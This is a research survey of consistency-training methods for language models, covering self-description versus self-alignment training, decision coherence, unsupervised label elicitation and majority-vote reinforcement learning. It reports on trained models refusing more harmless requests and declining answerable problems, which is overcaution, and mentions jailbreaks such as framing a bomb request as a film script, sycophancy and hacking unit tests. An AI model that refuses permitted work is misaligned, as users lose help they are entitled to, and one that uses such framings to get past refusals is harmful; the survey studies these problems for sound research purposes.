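None of the training studies above reports which answer in each contradictory pair changed after training, which would be the most direct evidence of which side a model gives up. The closest evidence comes from Akyürek and colleagues, who tested their model on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya was raised in the United States and that she was raised in Scotland. They report overall accuracy and how often the model got both claims right or accepted both. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

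| Model | Both right | Accepted both | Rejected both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.8% | 34.4% | 18.4% | 10.4% |
| Full method | 49.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| Contradictions only | 47.6% | 12.0% | 36.8% | 3.6% |

Training made the model accept both claims less often but reject both more often. The version trained without implications had the fewest contradictions, but it rejected both claims in more than a third of the pairs. Rejecting both is consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in France, but it means the model rejected the true claim along with the false one. These are totals, so we don't know how the model's answers to each pair changed or whether its earlier confidence predicted the change.

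According to *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026), errors that the base model makes with high confidence tend to resist correction by fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found a similar problem. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90% when premises only added new information, but accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premises contradicted what the model had learned.

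However, training can change what a model internally treats as true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that fine-tuning models to retract wrong answers brought their internal beliefs closer to the correctness labels in the training data. All three studies used correct answers from outside the model, so they provide only indirect evidence about conflicts between two of a model's own answers.

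*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compared models with an ideal Bayesian that receives advice against its first answer. Models were somewhat less likely to change an answer when their initial confidence was high, but opposing advice still moved their confidence about twice as far as it would have moved the ideal Bayesian's. A training method that collects answers after such advice could therefore record the adviser's view instead of the model's initial one.

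A rule that keeps the more confident of two contradictory answers could keep a different one depending on how developers measure confidence. In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stated confidence fell as a user kept talking, even when its accuracy was steady or rising. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns. A third measure, the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true, barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer.

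## Experiments that hold one side fixed and train the other

A solver that weighs confidence settles each contradiction separately, so a developer can't easily predict which answers it will change. The developer can instead decide in advance which kind of answer to change. In Pres and colleagues' terms, self-description trains a model's account of itself to fit its behaviour, and self-alignment trains its behaviour to fit its account.

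### One loss with two directions

*Self-CTRL* tested both directions on Llama 3.1 8B, using requests written to probe a model's safety rules. The researchers sorted the requests into ten categories, such as requests involving discrimination or personal data, and trained on 756 requests from eight of them. The model replied to each request in one chat. In a separate chat, it described its rule for that category in two or three sentences, stating what it will and won't write and under what conditions. Neither chat included what the model wrote in the other.

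A consistency score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 measures whether the reply follows the rule. If $y$ is the reply to request $x$, and $r$ is the rule for category $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\,\log p_\theta(r \mid c)\right]$$

The first term raises the probability of replies that follow the rules, and the second raises the probability of rules that fit the replies. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 trains only the behaviour, 0 trains only the rules, and 0.5 trains both.

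At each step, the model writes eight candidates for each side being trained. The method scores candidate rules against the model's most probable reply, and candidate replies against its most probable rule.

The most probable reply isn't always a typical one. Suppose a model complies with a request 60% of the time, in different words each time, and refuses 40% of the time, usually with the same sentence. Its most probable reply may then be the refusal, and training would favour a rule that the model refuses. The reference also comes from the current model, so it can drift during training. The researchers note that taking it from the original model would have tied consistency to the original answers.

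Rules and replies depend on the same weights, so training one can also change the other. When $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, the researchers limit this with an anchor, which mixed training lacks. For each prompt on the untrained side, they sample one answer from the original model and add a penalty that grows as the model being trained becomes less likely to give that answer. With enough samples, the penalty would be lowest when the model's probabilities on that side matched the original ones, but one sample per prompt only roughly approximates this.

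### What each direction changed

In one test, a user asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements and highlight minority candidates who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The original model offered to do the analysis, even though its rule prohibited content that promotes discrimination. After behaviour training, the model refused, and its rule still prohibited help with discrimination. After rule training, the model still asked for the statements, but its rule now prohibited only severe harms, such as instructions for suicide or recipes for explosives. Both kinds of training raised the consistency score from 0 to 1.

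The table shows how training affected the model more generally.

| Measure | Original | Rules trained (λ = 0) | Both trained (λ = 0.5) | Behaviour trained (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability gain | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Successful attacks on HarmBench | 15% | below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Refusals when the rule implies one | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |

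Simulatability gain measures how much a model's rules help predict its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed whether Llama would comply with 400 borderline requests, first without Llama's rules and then with them. The gain is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement, so 1 means the rules made the predictions perfect and a negative number means the rules made them worse. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies. The harmless requests came from real conversations with chatbots. For the last row, Gemini wrote new requests that Llama's rules implied it would refuse, and the researchers counted how often Llama refused them.

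The increase in refusals of harmless requests may be smaller than it looks, because *Self-CTRL* gives the original rate as 1% but describes the 3% rate after rule training as unchanged.

Behaviour training produced the safest model, but that model's rules were the least useful for predicting what it would do. Without the rules, Gemini's prediction accuracy rose from 73.0% for the original model to 78.5% after behaviour training. The reported gains imply that its accuracy with the rules was about 71% before and 72% after, so the rules reduced accuracy more after training. Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them mostly made it more cautious in general. They had expected better-aligned models to be easier to explain, but although this model became easier to predict, its own explanations didn't help.

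Rule training, by contrast, raised Gemini's accuracy with the rules to about 95%. This would help an auditor, because an honest account of low standards shows what needs fixing. But the training achieved that accuracy partly by overwriting the model's stated opposition to discrimination.

### Rules too vague to break

In early versions of the experiment, the model often learned to give the same rule, such as "be safe", for every kind of request. Since a judge can interpret nearly any reply as safe, the rule scored well even though it gave no indication of when the model would refuse. Claiming to refuse every request and then refusing every request would also be perfectly consistent.

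To prevent vague rules, the researchers merged overlapping principles into broader categories that each needed its own rule, and asked for specific criteria. They also replaced the single judge with a jury of eight copies of the original Llama. Four jurors followed moral theories such as utilitarianism, and the other four followed instructions that rejected those theories. A vague rule should divide the jury and get a lower average score. To prevent blanket refusal, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests unless the rule called for a refusal, and mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples.

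These measures only partly worked. Two of the published examples involve requests to give an AI assistant authority over people. After rule training, the model's rule for that category prohibited giving instructions for hacking credit card systems or for suicide. The rule correctly implies that the model will comply with the requests, but it doesn't mention AI authority. The jurors gave it full marks, although they were instructed to reject irrelevant rules.

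The jurors also judged only whether a reply follows the rule, not whether the rule predicts it. After mixed training, the model refused the admissions request and got a perfect score, although the quoted part of its rule prohibited only graphic violence and similar content. A refusal rarely breaks a rule about what not to write, so the jury's scores do little to discourage unnecessary refusals. The extra reward for engaging was meant to discourage them, but refusals of harmless requests still increased.

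Rule training also needs requests that the model refuses. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, it complied with almost every request from the start. Vague and specific rules fitted its behaviour equally well, so consistency improved but the rules became only slightly more useful for predicting refusals.

Vagueness isn't a problem when the score can be computed exactly. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama to write out the flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own bias. For half of the coins, the model learned only from flips and never from a statement of the bias. They then used rule training on 40 of these, rewarding the model for stating the probability of heads $p$ that best explained its own flips. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, the score is

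$$0.7\ln p + 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is −0.61 for a stated probability of 0.7 and −0.69 for 0.5. The true proportion always scores best, so a noncommittal answer can't win.

The training brought the model's stated biases closer to its own flips even for the ten coins left out of training. $R^2$ between the two rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average bias every time. A model that had learned the true biases of the other 90 coins scored 0.62.

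### Keeping the belief and teaching the decision

A model can also contradict itself by acting against its own beliefs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families to keep their beliefs and change their actions.

The researchers wrote 200 cases based on 20 public datasets about subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. Each model first estimated the probability of an event five times from the evidence alone, and the researchers took the average as its belief. In a new chat, the model received the same evidence along with a choice between two actions and the cost of each possible mistake. It then estimated the probability again and chose an action.

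In one case, a university student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to intervene with academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 ($c_{\text{FP}}$, the cost of a false positive), and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000 ($c_{\text{FN}}$, the cost of a false negative). If the probability of dropping out is $p$, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$ for intervening and $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$ for doing nothing. The two are equal at

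$$p^* = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}} = \frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 0.091$$

The model should intervene if it gives a probability of at least 0.091. At 0.8, the expected cost is 20 for intervening and 800 for doing nothing. If the costs of wrongly intervening and wrongly doing nothing were swapped, the threshold would be 0.909. A model that still gave a probability of 0.8 should then do nothing, because the expected cost would be 80, compared with 200 for intervening.

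The training target for each case was the original model's averaged belief, followed by the action that minimises expected cost under that belief. The researchers never used the actual outcome as a target, so the training preserves mistaken beliefs just as it preserves accurate ones. For example, a model that originally gave a student a 5% chance of dropping out learned to output 5% and take no action, even if the student did drop out.

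Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, each chose the action that contradicted its own stated belief in a quarter to a half of decisions. Choosing at random would contradict it half the time. Mentioning the costs also shifted the models' stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain, although costs are no evidence about whether a student will drop out.

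Training to answer without reasoning reduced this shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. The researchers use the untrained model's beliefs as the training targets and appear to compare the trained model against those same beliefs. If so, the comparison directly measures how well training preserved the original beliefs. Most of the forecasting experiments lacked such a measure.

### Which parts carried over to new problems

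The researchers tested the models on five subjects left out of training and on new ways of describing the costs. In some versions the choice was about buying insurance or placing a bet, and others gave only the ratio between the two costs.

For models that answered without reasoning, the decision rule carried over well to new subjects. Five of the six models had error rates within three percentage points of those on familiar subjects, and the sixth made fewer errors on the new ones. The rule carried over less well to new descriptions: when training left out a whole class of them, such as all those involving bets or trades, the models still acted against their beliefs in 16% to 43% of decisions.

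Beliefs showed the opposite pattern. New descriptions of the costs increased the shift in beliefs by at most 0.02, but new subjects doubled or tripled it. Training may have taught each model what to believe about familiar kinds of cases more than it taught the general habit of ignoring the costs.

The researchers also trained versions of the models that wrote out the calculation before answering. After this training, the three models that had reasoned best beforehand made mistakes in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar descriptions. But three of the six models did worse on entirely new classes of description than their untrained versions did when asked to reason. Learning one fixed calculation may have replaced a more flexible way of working through the problem.

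The stated belief may not be the right side to hold fixed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested models on medical diagnoses without training them. A model's stated probability and chosen action together predicted the true diagnosis better than the stated probability alone, though only slightly better for the strongest models. The actions therefore contained some information that the stated beliefs left out. Training a model to act only on its stated beliefs could discard that information, and a developer who measured only coherence wouldn't notice.

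### Declining when a cost is missing

In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the problems and replaced each with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. For these problems, the model had to state its belief, identify what was missing, and decline to choose an action.

Untrained models that answered without reasoning identified the situation correctly 11% to 43% of the time. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the others. But the trained models still acted against their beliefs in 12% to 27% of the problems where nothing was missing. Training them to reason first made them no better at spotting missing costs and usually worse at choosing actions.

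Dividing the work between two models gave better results than having one do everything. The first model, trained to answer without reasoning, checks whether a cost is missing. If so, it declines to answer. Otherwise, it passes the problem to the second model, which was trained only on complete problems and writes out the calculation. For five of the six models, this routed system got both parts right in 88% to 99% of problems, compared with 78% to 94% for a single trained model. For the smallest Gemma model, the two approaches were within two percentage points of each other.

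The training may make models decline too often, because the right action can be clear even when a cost is missing. Suppose a model estimates a 0.8 chance that the student will drop out, and is told that missing a dropout costs 1,000 but not what unnecessary support costs. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 800, so intervening is better unless unnecessary support costs more than 4,000. Few people would need the exact figure to decide, but the model is still trained to decline.

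Even a model that detects missing information may not act on it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave two reasoning models questions that lacked a necessary fact. While reasoning, a version of DeepSeek-R1 detected the omission 45.3% of the time, but it declined to answer only 18.6% of the time. The researchers then trained the models to judge whether a question can be answered before trying to solve it, and to stop if it can't. This raised the rate of declining from 18.6% to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 72.4% for a Qwen3 model.

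That training partly rewarded the model for consistency, which meant either calling a question unanswerable and declining it, or calling it answerable and answering it. The model could have earned the full consistency reward by calling every question answerable and answering it. A separate reward, based on labels showing which questions lacked information, made declining the better choice on those questions. DeepSeek's judgment changed along with its behaviour, and it now identified missing information 88.7% of the time. It also wrongly declined some complete questions, answering 92.4% of them, down from 100%, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

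Larger models won't necessarily solve this problem. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models about items added to the game Minecraft after a cut-off date and gave them reference pages that didn't mention those items. They found no significant link between a model's size or release date and how often it admitted that it didn't know. When models had no reference pages, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 less likely to admit not knowing and more likely to claim that the item didn't exist.

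All of these tests involve missing information, so a model could pass them without learning to recognise incomparable values.

### What the anchor protects and what leaks past it

The rule-trained and behaviour-trained Llama models scored 0.84 and 0.77 for consistency on new requests, far above the original model. Both experiments used the same consistency function, so what each model kept depended mainly on which side the researchers held fixed.

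The student's case shows why it matters which side is held fixed. Suppose a model gives a student who has failed nine courses an 80% chance of dropping out but does nothing. If training instead held the action fixed and changed the belief, the model would have to put that chance below 9.1% to make its belief and action coherent. Developers face the same choice when they train a model to answer an altered prompt as it answers the original one.

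However, an anchor doesn't completely protect the side it holds fixed. Rule training should have left Llama's behaviour unchanged, but it made HarmBench attacks somewhat less successful. Anchoring the rules also doesn't protect behaviour that the rules don't cover. Behaviour training made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The judges also influence the result. The researchers trained another copy of Llama with a judge that was not given the stated rule and assessed only whether the model would endorse its own reply. This copy was slightly better than the behaviour-trained model at refusing requests that its rules implied it would refuse. Much of the improvement in behaviour may therefore have come from the standards of the judge, the original Llama, rather than from the stated rules.

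The most reliable way to hold one side fixed is to freeze one model and train another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned separate explainer models to describe how a target model works. The target's weights stayed fixed, so its behaviour couldn't change. An explainer that started as a copy of the target described it better than other models did, including more capable ones. But the explanations could become outdated if developers trained the target further.

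A model's explanations can keep up with changes in its behaviour even when the explanations it is trained on stay fixed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain which parts of a prompt had influenced their answers, using a fixed set of explanations based on an earlier version's behaviour. The new explanations often fitted the current model better than the earlier version. When other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed to match, provided that the fixed explanations still agreed well enough with what the model was doing. This helps developers who want accurate explanations, but it could make it harder to preserve a model's stated principles by training on fixed targets.

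## Training on labels the model finds most mutually consistent

A developer who holds one side of a contradiction fixed has to decide which side to trust. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses the pretrained model to choose instead. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces ICM for tasks that people can't judge reliably. It argues that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that training only needs to bring them out.

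### How the search works

ICM gives each set of labels $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$, usually "true" or "false", and $P_\theta$ is the probability the base model gives that label after reading all the other statements with their labels. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. The term $I(D)$ counts violations of simple logical rules, such as the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50. Without the rules, labelling every statement "true" can score very well, because identical labels are easy to predict.

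No computer can try every possible set of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If that label breaks a rule, try every permitted way of labelling the two conflicting statements and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a small probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
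5. Repeat, sometimes returning to statements that already have labels, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

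The rules require opposite labels for statements 1 and 2, and for 3 and 4. The table compares three labellings that satisfy these rules, using invented probabilities and $\alpha = 50$.

| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (honesty, hacking) | 0.4 | −183 |
| 2 and 4 (honesty, correct code) | 0.9 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 (lying, hacking) | 0.8 | −45 |

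Suppose the search has reached the first labelling, which is also how the model answers when asked about each statement separately. It then returns to statement 4. Given the other three labels, the model assigns "true" a higher probability than "false", but labelling statement 4 true would contradict the label on statement 3. The algorithm compares the two permitted ways of labelling statements 3 and 4, and switches both labels.

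ICM replaced the model's original answer about hacking because the base model associates honesty with writing correct code, even though that answer never contradicted the one about honesty. The third labelling satisfies the same rules, and its labels also fit together well. ICM rejected it only because the base model doesn't associate lying and hacking with the word "harmless".

### Comparisons with human labels

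Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems, spotting common misconceptions, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths and mostly the 70B version for the rest. The table shows accuracy for each source of labels.

| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | Individual human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
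|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Chatbot replies | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

With a plain prompt, the base models scored 48% on the maths and 60% on the misconceptions, so at least 29% of the answers must have changed on each task. But a base model may misinterpret a plain prompt, so we can't conclude that ICM overwrote 29% of the model's beliefs.

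Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found evidence that this explains much of the improvement. Putting a couple of examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a plain prompt and one with many correct labels, although random labels carry no information about which answers are right. They also tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. Bootstrapping combined with the logical rules recovered 83% to 100% of the gap without directly maximising mutual predictability.

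Their other findings make the original results look less impressive. When they ran the published ICM code on the chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On the misconceptions task, the logical rules also leaked information about the correct answers. For example, four wrong answers to a question about European cities had to receive the same label because all four were wrong, so a model that recognised one mistake could label the other three correctly without judging them.

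Training on more data also favoured correct labels. Using about 30,000 correctly labelled examples instead of about 2,000 raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at that scale, but they suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, which its own labels can't do.

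ICM's mistakes also seem to follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and the model did worse with it. They suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the labels are easier for the model to learn from, but training on them could also strengthen its misunderstandings.

### An assistant trained without human labels

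Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Some training examples were thousands of tokens long, so the model could not read all the other examples at once when labeling one. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the part left out. When labels clashed, this version of ICM kept the one the model was most confident in and changed the others to fit.

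The labels marked which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on them, then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. They evaluated both assistants with a reward model from Claude 4 Opus.

On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good. It also reached similar chat scores about 2.5 times as quickly. The safety result suggests that the base model's standard for a safe reply was already close to the judge's. It doesn't show whether ICM would preserve safety standards that differ from the base model's.

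### Values the model doesn't find salient

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They pretended to like poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only the preferred one contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model doesn't associate the sun with better poems. So a developer who wants a model to have an unusual value can't expect ICM to produce labels that reflect it.

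The labels may also follow a concept other than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested bootstrapping and several ways of reading truth from a model's internal activity, though not ICM itself, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Canavan and colleagues think the character's agreement lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

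Widely shared moral judgments seem to be salient enough for ICM to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to everyday moral claims, for example that it's polite to quit a job without notice. For all four base models, ICM's labels matched human ones at least 81% of the time. On a second benchmark, ICM raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant. That benchmark leaves out ambiguous cases, so we can't infer much from the results about moral questions on which people disagree.

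ICM also made the models treat social groups more alike. On statements about whether particular groups have particular human rights, the average error rate fell from 12% for the base models to 4.1%. Mutual predictability may explain this, since labelling a statement about one group's rights as true makes the same label more probable for the same statement about another group. Mutual predictability would also push a model to treat two cases alike when there was good reason to distinguish them.

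Contested values are a harder case. Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on a mix of maths solutions and political claims typical of liberals or conservatives. Ideally, a method would give the maths confident labels and the political claims uncertain ones. But every method labelled both with about the same confidence. Training on such labels could give the model firm opinions on questions where it had no settled view.

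### Coherence as the probability of all the answers together

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They treat a model's answers to a whole list of prompts as a single policy, $\pi$. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that another model, the prior, gives to all those answers together:

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

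where $s_n$ is the $n$-th prompt. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

In their example about sauces, the prior gives a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, they put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of those four combinations has a 17.5% chance. Mustard is therefore more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup, so maximising coherence would replace the more popular answer to both questions with mayonnaise.

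Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe a policy. A standard compression method can store the answers in about $-\chi(\pi)$ bits, so the most coherent policy has the shortest description under the prior. Qiu and colleagues use this to prove a limit on overfitting. Suppose someone knows the correct answers to $N$ prompts drawn independently and uniformly from the full list. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy's accuracy on those prompts differs from its accuracy on the full list by at most

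$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 known answers and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is about 11 percentage points for a policy that takes 10 bits to describe and 32 points for one that takes 100. So a coherent policy that gets most of the known answers wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too.

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem concerns the choice of prior for methods that reward accuracy on known answers and penalise long descriptions. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers. The result holds only when $\delta$ is very small, so it covers near-worst cases. They point out that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and they haven't compared it with alternatives. They recommend a pretrained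 model as the prior because it has learned from a lot of data, which is a reasonable argument but not part of the proof.

Both theorems also require some known answers, but ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can work just as well with the right number of unlabelled prompts, because the prior already reflects the training data. They support this only with a heuristic argument. Their definition of coherence also assumes that prompt order doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of real language models.

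According to the theory, the prior determines which traits survive. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model as the prior to favour truth, a model of what people find easy to understand to favour clear writing, or a model with safety training to favour safe behaviour. The pretrained model can favour truth only if the true answers are more coherent under it than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, the process may settle on a consistent set of falsehoods.

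In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, one of a model's dispositions overwrote another. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. It then answered each question again while shown its other answers, for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which barely changed. Eventually the model answered a question about photosynthesis with phrases such as "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The emotional style spread even though there were three times as many scientific questions, so the more common style doesn't always prevail. They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

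In another experiment, the same kind of process raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on maths problems from 25% to 36%. Early trials were unstable and sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues had the model generate half of the new answers without showing it its latest answers, which kept the process closer to the original model.

### Rewarding the most common answer

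Majority-vote training chooses a label for each question separately. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that match it. In the sauce example, this would never favour mayonnaise, because mayonnaise isn't the most common answer to either question.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated rounds of this training do. If the most common answer has probability $p$, the ideal update raises it to

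$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its current behaviour. With a $\beta$ of 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way each time. He and colleagues give a theorem that the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. They assume that this answer stays the most common and that every update makes it more probable. (The updates also have to remain large enough, since ever-smaller increases could stop short of 100%.) In the limit, the model loses all its other answers but keeps the relative frequencies of its different ways of reaching the winning one.

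Taking more votes doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. If it answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority of 5 votes is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. If it answers correctly 60% of the time, the figures are 68% and 98%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows more generally that, for questions with two possible answers, more samples make the vote more stable but can't correct a wrong majority.

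He et al. tested these predictions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. At first, majority-vote training on about 17,000 maths problems improved accuracy at least as much as training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

Rewards based on the model's own confidence can fail in other ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually when the model was rewarded for differing from random guessing at each token, as it did with majority voting.

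To see whether training corrected mistakes or only made the model more confident, He and colleagues trained it separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only 3 cases. In the other 22, training made the model more confident in its initial top answer.

Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two problems it had not trained on went from wrong to right. They attribute this to a general increase in confidence, which helps wherever the model's favoured answer is correct. They also found that training on small datasets avoided collapse, apparently because it changed the model less.

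The same process can strengthen a model's existing behaviour as well as its factual answers. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with majority voting on harmful requests made models refuse more if they mostly refused at the start, and comply more if they mostly complied. The effect on refusals was stronger because refusals resemble one another and easily form a majority, while harmful replies vary more.

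He et al. think that rewards from outside the model, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof, are more promising for long training runs because they don't depend on what the model already believes. But no program can check whether honesty matters more than kindness, so developers who want to train a model's values without human labels have fewer alternatives to the model's own judgment.

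## Experiments on which behaviours consistency training strengthens or removes

Developers who rely on a model's own judgment can still choose which of its judgments to copy. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when asked directly, but explain it when the request is framed as a film script. If developers trust the refusal, they can train the model to refuse in both cases. The results depend on the quality of the copied answers, and consistency training has sometimes worsened serious flaws that models already had.

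### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two methods of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Both methods pair a clean prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", with a wrapped version that adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark that a maths expert usually answers 5.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. Before training, the model answers the clean prompt, say with "4". Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. These target answers stay fixed during training, much as *Self-CTRL* held either rules or behaviour fixed.

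Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the network's internal activity instead. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $p$, and let $\theta_0$ be the original weights. ACT minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2\right]$$

The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because matching every token made training unstable. To test whether the idea could work, Irpan and colleagues first copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

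The main experiments used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared consistency training with two baselines. The first was DPO, with the clean answer preferred and the wrapped answer rejected. The second was fine-tuning on "stale" answers from older models, which for Gemini were GPT-3.5 Turbo in the sycophancy experiment and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the jailbreak experiment. The table shows Gemini's results as percentages. The first two columns come from models trained against sycophancy, and the last two from models trained against jailbreaks.

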